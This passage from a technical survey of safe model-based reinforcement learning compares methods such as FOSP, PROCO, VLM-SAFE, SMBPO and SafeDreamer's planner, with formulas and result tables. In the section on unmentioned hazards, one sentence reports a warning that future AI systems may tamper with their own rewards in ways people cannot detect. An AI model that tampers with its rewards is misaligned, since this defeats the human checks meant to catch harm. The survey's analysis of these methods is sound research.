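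For the practice stage, FOSP freezes this policy and trains a second one alongside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the program picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's predicted reward minus its predicted cost, each divided by its maximum. The published value of α is 10. If reward and cost both lie between 0 and 1 after scaling, the better action has at most a 55 per cent chance of being picked. Either the program chooses between the policies almost evenly, or the formula in the code differs from the printed one.

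Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five camera-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. For every task, they recorded 200 episodes each from a random, a safe and an unsafe policy. After offline training on these recordings, the average cost per episode over the five tasks was 7.6 for FOSP and 7.8 for SafeDreamer. After 500,000 steps of practice, it was 0.5 for FOSP and 1.0 for SafeDreamer. FOSP earned clearly more reward at both stages, but most of the reduction in cost came from practice, when violations actually happen.

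With mostly safe recordings, the policy earned high rewards but often violated the constraint, and with mostly unsafe recordings it became too cautious. Cao and colleagues attribute both failures to poor cost predictions from a world model trained on unbalanced data.

They also trained a real robot arm to reach a target without touching obstacles. Of its 200 recorded trajectories, which a person had steered, 50 included contact with an obstacle. The arm then faced three new tasks with different obstacles or targets, with 20 trials per task at each stage:

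| Stage | Trials that reached the target | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 20–40% | 50–60% |
| During practice | 35–45% | 40–45% |
| After practice | 50–65% | 20–30% |

Practice helped, but the arm still hit something in at least one trial in five.

### A written rule supplies the cost

An engineer can often say what counts as a violation even if no recording shows one. PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, uses a large language model to turn such a statement into code that calculates cost. The language model receives a description of the constraint, an explanation of every number in the robot's observation, and an instruction to be somewhat stricter than the constraint requires.

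PROCO tests whether the code flags all of the known unsafe examples, of which there are at most 100, and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe recordings. If the code fails either test, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

In one task, a robot had to push a box without coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. The first version of the code used the 0.3-metre limit exactly and flagged only 2 per cent of the safe data. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 per cent, and the third used 0.45 metres. Code written from a correct description can still miss violations. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the first version already had a 5 per cent margin but missed two of the 100 unsafe examples. The robot's observation gives its speed only at the end of each step, and it may have moved faster during the step.

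Next, the world model generates the unsafe samples that the recordings lack. PROCO starts from a recorded state, takes the current policy's action, adds random noise, and predicts one step ahead with five networks. If the code flags any of the five predictions, PROCO keeps the sample and marks it as unsafe. The strict margin helps because a robot heading for a pillar enters the flagged zone well before it would hit the pillar, so one predicted step is more often enough to produce an unsafe sample. In the navigation tasks, longer predictions made the policies less safe.

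To recognise irrecoverable states, PROCO learns a value based on the worst violation still to come, where a cost critic would add up all future costs:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V(s′)}

The function h is positive in unsafe states and negative in safe ones. V(s′) is the lowest Q among the actions available in the next state s′. For imagined samples, PROCO uses the worst of the predicted next states. If Q is positive for every action, the state counts as irrecoverable. Suppose h is 1 in unsafe states and −1 in safe ones, and a violation is unavoidable within k steps. Then Q is at least −1 + 2γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this bound is positive for k up to 68, so Q can signal danger long before the violation.

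Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline methods and trained them on the recordings that contained no violations. In the table, a cost of 1 equals the limit, a reward of 0 equals the lowest return in the recordings, and a reward of 1 equals the highest.

| Method | Safe tasks out of 17: alone → with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
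| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The large gain in safety comes with a large loss of reward. On seven of the 15 tasks where FISOR became safe, its reward was below 0.1, so some of these policies may be safe mainly because they achieve very little. PROCO also benefits from checking its code against data. Without any rounds of this feedback, its average cost with FISOR was 1.45 instead of 0.60. That check includes the unsafe examples, so the method still gets some help from past violations.

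### A vision-language model scores the scene

It is hard to list every dangerous situation in driving. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to rate recorded scenes from a driving simulator. The model receives the front camera's image and the car's speed, and returns a safety score α between 0 and 1. The prompt gives reference points, such as 1.0 for an empty highway, 0.3 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian in the car's lane.

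A world model learns to predict these scores along with reward and cost, so the vision-language model is not needed during policy training or driving. The predicted score then scales how strongly the policy learns from a rewarding action:

w = (ε + (1 − ε)α) · exp(βAʳ)

where ε is a small minimum. In a dangerous state, all actions receive less weight, but their ranking stays the same. The score therefore cannot teach the policy to brake instead of accelerating. That still depends on a conventional cost, which the simulator calculates from collision risk, distances to other objects and lane departures.

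The vision-language model's scores generally fell as the simulator's cost rose, but they could remain high in the most dangerous states, where a collision was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues suggest that some of these were rear-end collisions, which the front camera could not show. To correct the scores, they used the simulator's cost, the signal the model was meant to improve on, to find such states and capped their scores at 0.4, the prompt's reference point for a yellow light.

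Adding the scores lowered average cost in all six groups of driving tasks, for example from 21.6 to 18.8 on a four-lane road. Some of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Compared with four other methods, including FOSP, VLM-SAFE had the lowest cost in three groups and the highest in the right-turn group. It completed 20 per cent of the four-lane routes, while an offline method with no explicit safety constraint completed 59 per cent.

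### A hazard that nobody mentioned

Suppose the wheeled robot moves to a building with a staircase leading down, and neither the recordings nor the written rule includes stairs.

A world model that has never seen stairs is unlikely to generate them, so a person who would immediately recognise the danger in an imagined clip will probably not get the chance to label it. If the recordings show stairs but no falls, ReQueST should work, as it did with the arena's edge. The method still depends on people recognising harm when they see it, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering with their own rewards that people cannot detect.

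With FOSP, a robot may have to have an accident, such as falling down the stairs, to learn about the danger. The robot arm learned about unfamiliar obstacles by colliding with them, which is acceptable if the obstacle is a small block and the collision doesn't break the arm.

PROCO's code for the pushing task checks only the distances to hazards and pillars. Even if the world model perfectly predicted a fall down stairs, the code would return a cost of 0. The unsafe examples would reveal this gap only if one of them involved stairs. An engineer could fix it by adding a sentence to the description, provided that the robot's sensors detect stairs and somebody thinks of them in time.

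A vision-language model has the best chance of recognising a hazard its instructions omit. The prompt used by Qu and colleagues does not mention fog, yet the model gave a foggy mountain road a score of 0.65 and cited poor visibility. But the model rates only recorded scenes, so it cannot flag a new hazard while the car is driving. The driving policy also uses a simplified overhead view, which may not show debris or a damaged road surface.

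## Penalising predicted violations in the reward

One way to train an agent to avoid predicted violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model predicts one, and otherwise train the agent as usual. The size of the penalty is hard to choose, as Achiam and colleagues found with their four-legged robot. Thomas and colleagues' Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) includes a way to calculate a sufficient penalty instead of finding one by trial and error.

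### Too late to brake

Their example is a car that is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time, much like the robot speeding toward a pillar. Thomas and colleagues divide all states into three kinds:

- A state is a violation if it belongs to a set that the engineer specifies, such as all states in which the car touches a person.
- A state is irrecoverable if it is not a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one.
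- All other states are safe.

The engineer does not have to specify which states are irrecoverable, because that depends on how the car moves and brakes, which the agent can learn.

If a car can no longer avoid a collision, it will collide before it could have stopped, so the agent never has to look further ahead than the car's longest stopping time. Thomas and colleagues generalise this by assuming that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the agent does.

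### Calculating the penalty

SMBPO trains the agent on a modified problem in which violations are absorbing, meaning that once the agent enters one, it stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. C must be large enough that the most rewarding route to a violation is worth less than the least rewarding safe behaviour. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest ordinary rewards.

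1. An unsafe action leads to a violation within H* steps. At best, the agent receives r_max until then and −C forever after, which is worth [r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever. At worst, it receives r_min at every step, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ).
3. Requiring the value in step 1 to be lower than the value in step 2, and solving for C, gives

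C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With such a C, the optimal policy takes a safe action whenever one exists. (Strictly, the exponent should be H* + 1, because the unsafe action itself takes a step. At γ = 0.99 this makes little difference.)

The table shows the result for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The last column converts the endless series of penalties into a single deduction, C / (1 − γ), at the moment of the violation. For comparison, the highest possible discounted return is 100.

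| H* | Weight of a reward H* steps away | C must exceed | Equivalent single deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,100 |

An agent with 500 steps left before the violation can collect up to 99.3 of the possible 100 in discounted reward. Discounting also reduces the penalty to less than 1 per cent of its weight, so the penalty must be very large to cancel that gain. A drone that has flown too far to return on its remaining charge, for example, is already irrecoverable but may fly normally for several more minutes.

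In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result by a different method. If the time to failure has an upper bound, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy both safe and as rewarding as any safe policy can be. The penalty their formula gives also grows exponentially with the time to failure. They suggest penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable. For the drone, this would mean a penalty for leaving the range from which it can return, if the engineer can calculate that range. A discount factor closer to 1 also helps. At γ = 0.999, the bound for 500 steps falls from 151 to 0.65, but changing γ also changes which behaviour is optimal.

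The bound covers the worst-case placement of rewards, so a much smaller penalty can be enough. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simulated satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts too far away. When it earned reward only for settling at the right distance, any penalty above zero was enough. They then rewarded it for being near that distance at any speed, so it could earn reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. In that case, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward for one step.

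### When the model is uncertain

So far, the calculation assumes a perfect model of what the agent's actions lead to. To allow for a learned model, Thomas and colleagues have it predict a set of possible next states, T̂(s, a). They call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state.

The agent then judges each action by the worst state in the set. Ordinary reinforcement learning calculates the value Q(s, a) of an action by repeatedly applying the Bellman operator, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Thomas and colleagues replace it with a "Bellmin" operator:

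Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ in T̂(s, a) of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the modified reward, which equals −C in a violation. Each application of the operator shrinks the difference between any two sets of estimates by at least a factor of γ, so repeated application converges to a single set of estimates. These never exceed the true values, because the operator takes the minimum over a set of next states that includes the true one.

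Their main theorem follows from this. Suppose that the model is calibrated, C exceeds the bound, and some action in the current state has a pessimistic value of at least r_min / (1 − γ). Then the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. Every unsafe action has a true value below that threshold and a pessimistic value no higher than its true value, so only a safe action can have a pessimistic value that reaches the threshold.

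The agent therefore needs only short predictions to choose safely, but the theorem does not cover states in which no action reaches the threshold. Thomas and colleagues expect such states far from the training data, where the set of possible next states must be large to include the true one. They consider it plausible that a suitable action exists in states the agent has already visited.

### From the theorem to an algorithm

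SMBPO builds on model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which improves its policy on short model-generated trajectories and has no safety features. SMBPO's model is an ensemble of networks, whose predictions could in principle form the set T̂(s, a). But Thomas and colleagues found that averaging over the networks worked better than taking the minimum, probably because the minimum was too cautious and hindered exploration.

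This change removes the protection that the theorem relies on. Suppose the wheeled robot can take a tight turn past a pillar. Four of five networks predict that it will get through to a state worth 40, while the fifth predicts a collision, worth −11 at C = 0.11. All five predict that a wide turn leads to a state worth 25. The wide turn scores higher under the minimum (25 against −11), but the tight turn scores higher under the average (29.8 against 25), so a robot using the average takes the tight turn and hits the pillar if the fifth network is right. The wide turn would have the higher average only if C were above 0.35, more than three times what the formula requires.

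SMBPO differs from the theory in other ways. The true H* is unknown, so Thomas and colleagues simulate trajectories of H = 10 steps and hope that this is long enough. A longer horizon would be more likely to cover H*, but would give prediction errors more time to compound. SMBPO recalculates C after every episode from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, so C may be too small until the agent has encountered the full range of rewards. SMBPO also approximates the values with a neural network and chooses actions partly at random.

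The training data are 10 per cent real steps and 90 per cent imagined ones. When a real or imagined step ends in a violation, SMBPO sets the value of the next state to −C / (1 − γ).

### Fewer falls in simulation

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Cheetah, the four-legged Ant and a Humanoid. All four earned reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. Hopper, Ant and Humanoid violated the constraint by falling over, and Cheetah by touching the ground with its head (the task is called Cheetah-no-flip). A violation ended the episode. The standard versions of some of these tasks give a constant bonus for every step the robot stays up. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus because it already rewards safety.

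They compared SMBPO with two versions of MBPO, one with C = 0 and one with the bonus restored, and with four model-free methods for safe learning:

- Recovery RL trains a separate critic to estimate danger, and switches to a recovery policy when the danger is too high.
- Lagrangian relaxation limits the estimated risk with a weight that adjusts itself during training.
- Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL) does the same and also rejects actions that its critic considers too risky.
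- Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) subtracts the estimated risk from the reward.

Averaged over five runs per method, SMBPO earned at least as much reward as the model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations. Both use the same kind of model, so this difference is good evidence that the penalty itself helps. Even with C = 0, MBPO has some incentive to avoid falling, because a fall ends the episode and stops any further reward.

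When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. The theory does not account for this slowdown, because it only establishes that any penalty above the bound gives the same optimal behaviour. The agent still has to learn that behaviour, and a high penalty discourages it from trying actions near the boundary.

Two other groups have tested SMBPO since. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, ran it on a cart balancing a pole, a flying robot and two navigation tasks from Safety Gym. The model-based methods, including SMBPO and plain MBPO, had fewer violations during training than five model-free safe methods. MBPO does nothing specific to prevent violations, so part of SMBPO's lead over model-free methods probably comes from needing less real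 experience. Yu and colleagues' own method, which combines a constraint with a check that overrides dangerous actions, had the fewest violations on every task but sometimes earned slightly less reward.

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, repeated the four walking and running tasks with three runs per method. SMBPO again did far better than Lagrangian relaxation and RCPO. Their own model-free method trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an action leads to a violation, and deducts a penalty from the reward in proportion to that probability. It did better than SMBPO on Hopper and Humanoid and slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah, so penalties can work without a learned world model. However, the method also ends an episode as soon as the estimated risk passes 90 per cent. This prevents the fall in a simulator, but a real robot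 about to fall will usually fall anyway.

### A fixed penalty or a cost limit

A fixed penalty works best when the aim is zero violations and the agent can achieve it. The penalty then has, in theory, the same effect as a constraint, and the designer can use any reinforcement-learning algorithm without choosing a cost limit. The penalty's exact size may not matter much. In a small grid world, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reports good results with penalties of 1, 5 and 10, while a penalty of 0.001 had almost the same effect as no penalty.

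Cost limits can be hard to set. In the experiments of *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian did worse on both reward and safety with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 25. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue that a better reward function makes a separate cost and limit unnecessary. Their agent sets the penalty for entering an unsafe state to the lowest value it has estimated so far minus the highest. On a Safety Gym task in which any collision ended the episode, this agent failed far less often than CPO and a Lagrangian method, both with a cost limit of 0, but it also earned less reward.

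The case for a limit is stronger when some risk is acceptable. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that adds 1 unit of reward but has a 10 per cent chance of a collision, and the owner accepts an average of 0.05 collisions per trip. The best policy within this limit takes the shortcut on half of all trips. With a fixed penalty P for each collision, the shortcut adds 1 − 0.1P to the expected reward. The robot always takes it if P is below 10 and never takes it if P is above 10. If P is exactly 10, the robot has no reason to prefer taking the shortcut on half of its trips to any other fraction. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to argue that penalties alone are unsuitable for problems that permit some risk.

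Chance causes further trouble for the calculation of C. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which an action counts as safe if the agent can keep the probability of a later violation below p. Every other action must lead to a violation within H steps with a probability of at least q. One of their conditions is

C > [r_max(1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγᴴ − p)

They also state that q can never exceed p. In that case the denominator is negative, and for rewards between 0 and 1 no penalty can satisfy the inequality from which the formula is derived. An action with a risk just below p is almost as dangerous as one just above it, so a penalty cannot reliably deter only the second. The formula works if safe and dangerous actions differ widely in risk. With p = 0.01, q = 0.5 and H = 10, C must exceed 1.24, about 12 times the value for a deterministic environment. Thomas and colleagues left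 experiments on stochastic environments for future work.

*CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalties can also make training updates more variable and policies too cautious. Another problem arises when a single score combines reward and safety. Many algorithms, including SMBPO, train two critics and use the lower estimate to avoid overrating an action. But the lower total may combine a cautious estimate of reward with an optimistic estimate of danger. In *COP-Q* (2026), a method with a combined score learned quickly on two walking robots, but its final policies fell more often than those of a method that prioritises safety, especially on the hopper and the humanoid.

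SMBPO also treats all violations as equally bad and as final. This suits a fall or a serious crash, but not the hazard zones of the standard Safety Gym tasks, because a robot can cross those and carry on. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method and suggest scaling the penalty to the harm, so that breaking a vase is penalised less than hitting a baby.

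## Choosing actions by planning under a cost limit

A penalty in the reward affects behaviour only through training. An agent with a world model can also apply a cost limit each time it chooses an action, by simulating many possible plans and rejecting those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit.

Planners of this kind use model-predictive control. At each step, the agent searches for the best sequence of actions over the planning horizon H, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Replanning limits the effect of prediction errors, because each new plan starts from what the agent has observed. The search is difficult because there are too many possible plans to try them all. Safety Gym's Point robot, for example, has two controls, so a 15-step plan consists of 30 numbers.

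### The constrained cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method draws candidate plans from a normal distribution, scores them, and keeps a few of the best (the elites). It then refits the distribution's mean and standard deviation to the elites and draws the next candidates from the new distribution, so the search gradually concentrates on promising plans.

Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a cost limit by changing how the cross-entropy method picks the elites. If enough candidates meet the limit, the elites are those with the highest reward among them. Otherwise, the elites are the candidates with the lowest cost, whatever their reward. The search can therefore begin even if no candidate meets the limit.

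Suppose the wheeled robot is heading for a goal behind a pillar. For simplicity, each plan holds one steering angle throughout, with negative angles to the left. The planner draws six candidate angles from a distribution with a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 20°. The cost limit is 0.5 per plan, and the planner keeps two elites.

| Candidate | Steering angle | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Meets the limit |
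|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −24° | 4.0 | 0.3 | yes |
| B | −10° | 8.1 | 1.2 | no |
| C | −2° | 9.5 | 3.0 | no |
| D | 6° | 9.0 | 2.1 | no |
| E | 18° | 7.0 | 0.2 | yes |
| F | 30° | 4.5 | 0.0 | yes |

Of the three candidates that meet the limit, E and F have the highest rewards and become the elites. Their angles have a mean of 24° and a standard deviation of 6°, so nearly all of the next candidates will pass to the right of the pillar. The tighter turns among them earn more reward, so later rounds move the mean back toward the tightest turn that meets the limit. If the limit were 0.1, only F would meet it, and the planner would keep the two candidates with the lowest costs, which are again E and F.

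Without a cost limit, the elites would be C and D, with a mean of 2°, and the robot would drive into the pillar. A penalty may not prevent this. If 2 is deducted per unit of cost, E has the best score (6.6) and B the second best (5.7), but the mean of their angles is 4°, which is again towards the pillar.

The limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If A's reward were 5, the elites would be A and E, which pass the pillar safely on opposite sides, but their mean of −3° would hit it. The standard deviation would be 21°, so later rounds could still settle on one side.

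Wen and Topcu ran whole candidate policies in a simulated navigation task, not a world model, to measure their reward and cost. In all four versions of the task, their method ended with policies that met the cost limit, while CPO needed many more samples or never met it. They still expected their method to be less sample-efficient than gradient-based ones in general, because it can evaluate a policy only by trying it. The extra trials matter much less in a world model, where each one takes only computing time and can't hurt anyone.

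They also proved that the search converges under certain conditions, though possibly only to a local optimum. One condition is that the number of samples keeps growing from round to round. A planner that stops after a few rounds of fixed size does not meet this condition, so the proof gives little evidence about the quality of its plans.

### Planning for the worst prediction

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, adapted the method to plans in a learned model. An ensemble of four or five networks predicts the next state, and a separate classifier labels each predicted state as safe (0) or a violation (1). The planner averages reward over the networks, but for cost it takes the worst prediction at each step:

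cost of plan = Σ βᵗ · max over networks of c(sₜ₊₁)

In the earlier example of a tight turn past a pillar, four networks predicted success and the fifth predicted a collision. Averaging their predictions favoured the turn. The robust method would reject it if another candidate had no predicted violation.

If every candidate is predicted to violate a constraint, the planner keeps those with the lowest cost. At β = 0.4 and a horizon of eight steps, a violation on the first step counts for more than violations on all seven later steps combined. The planner therefore tends to postpone a collision, which leaves time to find a better plan.

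Liu and colleagues compared this planner with two others that deducted a large penalty for violations. One used the ordinary cross-entropy method, and the other picked the best of 5,000 random plans. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

| Safety Gym task | Robust method | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random plans with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
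| Point, easier goal task | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, harder goal task | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, easier goal task | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder goal task | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust planner earned slightly less reward. All three planners used the same models and sampled predicted trajectories in the same way, so the comparison is good evidence for filtering plans instead of penalising them. It doesn't show how much the worst-case cost contributed.

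Liu and colleagues' explanation of the difference is similar to the pillar example. Near a hazard, fewer than half of the elites may be safe. A method with a penalty still averages over all the elites, which pulls the next round toward unsafe plans. Their planner refits the distribution to only the safe candidates, even if there are few. The drawback is that a single safe candidate gives a standard deviation of zero, which ends the search at once.

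### SafeDreamer's online planner

SafeDreamer's planner, online safety-reward planning (OSRP), runs the constrained cross-entropy method inside the world model. For every decision, it goes through these steps:

1. The world model combines the new observation with its recurrent state to produce the current model state.
2. The planner sets up a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation for each control at each of the next H = 15 steps.
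3. It draws 500 action sequences from this distribution and may add some from a policy network, the reward-driven actor. The world model generates an imagined trajectory for each.
4. Working backwards from the last step, the planner calculates the TD(λ) returns for reward and cost. It also adds up the discounted predicted costs, J_H = Σ γᵗĉₜ, without the cost critic.
5. It scales J_H to the length of a whole episode and accepts the trajectory if the result is below the cost limit b.
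6. If it has accepted at least a set number of trajectories, it ranks these by their reward return. Otherwise it ranks all trajectories by their scaled cost, lowest first.
7. It refits the distribution to the top k sequences and goes back to step 3, for six rounds in total.
8. It draws one sequence from the final distribution, and the robot carries out the first action.

The reward-driven actor learns inside the world model to maximise reward, ignoring cost. It can propose effective plans that random sampling would rarely produce, and step 5 filters out the dangerous ones. Huang and colleagues include it to speed up the search and avoid excessive caution. It supplies 25 sequences per round when the robot receives a list of measurements, but none in the camera tasks.

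The planner generates 3,000 sequences for each decision, a total of 45,000 imagined steps. The robot repeats each action four times, so an episode of 1,000 simulator steps has 250 decisions and requires more than 11 million imagined steps. Because planning is so slow, Huang and colleagues also developed a version of SafeDreamer that acts with a trained policy network and uses the world model only during training.

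A weakness of step 8 is that the planner has not tested the exact sequence it draws. Liu and colleagues' planner instead returns the best candidate it has evaluated. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) uses the mean of the final distribution, which is also untested. The choice hardly matters once the distribution is narrow. But if the distribution still covers routes on both sides of a pillar, the mean or a random draw may lead into the pillar.

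### What the cost test allows

Step 5 accepts a trajectory if

(J_H / H) · L < b

where L is the length of an episode. The test treats the rest of the episode as a repetition of the next 15 steps. With L = 1,000 and b = 2, J_H must stay below 2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03. One certain collision gives a scaled cost of about 67, so the plan fails by a wide margin. Even a 3 per cent chance of a single unsafe step is enough for the planner to reject it.

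A limit of 2 does not permit two violations per episode, because the planner cannot carry unused cost forward. Even after 900 steps without any cost, the robot is not allowed to cross the corner of a hazard for one step.

The test is also very sensitive to errors in the cost model. If the model predicts a cost of 0.002 per step (0.00204 with discounting at γ = 0.997) in a perfectly safe room, the total over 15 steps reaches 0.03 and the planner rejects every plan. It then ranks plans by predicted cost alone, ignoring reward, even though the differences in predicted cost in a safe room are mostly noise.

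At b = 0, any positive error would have this effect. Huang and colleagues found that the limit of 2 in the camera tasks consistently led to almost no cost. This limit seems to serve mainly as an allowance for prediction errors.

This allowance is easy to use up. For example, if unsafe samples get ten times the weight in the cost model's loss, a true risk of 1 in 5,000 per step looks like 1 in 500, or 0.002. A designer who reweights the samples may therefore also have to raise b.

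In the tasks without a camera, where b is 0, the test as printed would reject every plan, because it requires a cost strictly below b and costs are never negative. The program presumably also accepts a cost equal to b in these tasks.

The published description defines L only as the episode length, which could mean 1,000 simulator steps or 250 decisions, because each action is repeated four times. With L = 250, J_H could go up to 0.12, and the planner would tolerate an error of about 0.008 per imagined step. If each predicted cost covers all four repetitions of an action, L = 250 would be the consistent choice, and L = 1,000 would make the test four times too strict.

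*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* suggests that any fixed cost threshold is hard to choose. It reports tests of several thresholds in a constrained cross-entropy planner with a three-step horizon. When the planner summed only the predicted costs within the horizon, the threshold had to be tiny, because a threshold of 1 could allow the robot one violation every three steps, or about 70 in a 200-step episode.

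Adding the cost critic's estimate let the planner account for costs further in the future, but early in training the critic predicted high costs for all plans because the policy was still unsafe. Reward started to rise only when these estimates fell below the threshold. Very low thresholds almost stopped learning, while higher ones led to a steep increase in violations.

The same paper proposes an adaptive threshold. The planner calculates the average predicted reward and cost of plans that the current policy suggests, and accepts any plan that does at least as well on both. If no plan qualifies, it uses the policy's suggestions. A constant error in predicted cost doesn't affect which plans qualify, because it shifts the threshold and the cost of each plan by the same amount. But the less safe the policy is, the looser the threshold, and the paper acknowledges that violations may occur early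 in training.

### Danger beyond the horizon

Suppose the robot needs 40 decisions to brake from full speed to a stop, slowing at a constant rate. While braking, it travels as far as it would in 20 decisions at full speed, so it has to start braking when the pillar is at least 20 full-speed decisions away. With a horizon of 15, the planner first predicts the collision when the pillar is 15 decisions away. Even if the robot then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the pillar at half its full speed.

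The robot may not even brake that hard. A plan passes the cost test if the collision comes just after step 15, so the plan with the highest reward may slow the robot only slightly. The same can happen at each later decision, so the robot may keep postponing the collision in its plans until it no longer can.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that OSRP may fail when the robot has to detect a hazard earlier than the horizon permits. Their variant OSRP-Lag also uses the cost critic, subtracting a weighted estimate of long-term cost when it ranks the accepted plans. It was more cautious than OSRP on a task with many obstacles. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest a cost model that predicts risk further ahead. A longer horizon would also help, but it takes more computing time, lets prediction errors compound over more steps and enlarges the planner's search space.

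A more accurate world model would not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues ran a planner in the true simulator with the same horizon and number of rounds as OSRP, and it struggled among moving obstacles. If it struggled because it had no cost critic, OSRP has the same weakness, since OSRP calculates a cost return with its critic but does not use that return to accept or rank plans. The simulator-based planner also had no reward critic, which is another reason not to attribute its difficulty to the missing cost critic alone.

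### Manoeuvres that random sampling misses

In SafeDreamer's box-pushing task, the Point robot can push fastest by wedging its head into a gap in the middle of the box. The SafeDreamer version with a trained policy network learned to do this, but OSRP and OSRP-Lag had difficulty finding it. Huang and colleagues suspect that OSRP and OSRP-Lag considered too few plans and that those plans were too short.

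Precise manoeuvres are hard to find by random sampling. As a rough example, suppose the steering has to be on the correct side at all 15 steps, and random sampling gets each step right half the time. Only one sequence in 32,768 is right throughout, so a round of 500 has about a 1.5 per cent chance of including one. The cross-entropy method can still build up such a plan over several rounds if partly correct plans earn extra reward, but a robot that narrowly misses the gap may get no extra reward for coming close.

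A policy network has more opportunities to learn the manoeuvre, because it keeps what it has learned from one episode to the next. Planning works better when the situation changes quickly. In the task with moving obstacles, OSRP earned more reward than the version with a trained policy, possibly because it predicts the obstacles' movements before each action.

A cost limit makes the search even harder, because the planner must find plans that are both safe and useful. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated task where a round tool had to push a block past an obstacle without leaving a lane. With exact predictions and 1,200 samples per round, the constrained cross-entropy method left the block 21 pixels from the goal on average and almost never broke a constraint. With goals farther away,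 the error grew to 56 and then 88 pixels, while violations stayed below 4 per cent of steps.

With a learned world model, the error at the original goal was 105 pixels. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues attribute such failures to a smaller sample of 300 plans, which rarely includes one that is both safe and useful. The learned model's errors may also have contributed.

In a simpler navigation task, an obstacle blocked the lane so that no route to the goal met both constraints. The constrained cross-entropy method broke neither constraint but never reached the goal in 20 runs. The proposed method, TierCEM, filters candidates by one constraint at a time, in order of priority, and can treat progress toward the goal as the first constraint. It reached the goal in all 20 runs and broke only the lowest-priority constraint. This is useful if the robot is allowed to leave its lane in an emergency, but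 standing still is better if both constraints protect people.

Combining a planner with a trained policy can help with difficult manoeuvres. The planner in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* includes the policy's suggestions among its candidates. The robot follows the plan only if the critics predict at least as much reward and no more cost for its first action than for the policy's action. More than 60 per cent of actions came from the planner. On box pushing, the combination did much better than either the planner or the policy alone.

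## Training a policy on imagined trajectories with a cost limit

SafeDreamer's planner generates 45,000 imagined steps for every decision, whereas a policy network trained inside the world model chooses an action in a single pass. Over many updates, the network can also learn precise manoeuvres that random sampling misses, such as wedging the robot's head into the gap in the box.

The finished policy still uses the world model's encoder and recurrent state to process each image, but it no longer simulates what an action will lead to, so nothing stops it if it misjudges an unusual arrangement of obstacles. Training also applies the cost limit to an average over many situations, rather than to each plan as a planner does. A policy trained for one limit needs more training to meet another, whereas an engineer can change a planner's limit at any time.

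### The Lagrangian

Training needs a single number to improve, but a CMDP has two, the return J(π) and the cost C(π). The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

The solution of the CMDP is the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

To see why, imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses λ to make L as low as possible.

- If C(π) is above b, the opponent can make L as low as they like by choosing a huge λ.
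- If C(π) is at or below b, a positive λ can only raise L or leave it unchanged. The opponent chooses λ = 0, and L equals J(π).

The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet the limit.

In practice, an algorithm improves the policy a little with λ fixed, then adjusts λ with a learning rate α, and repeats:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − b))

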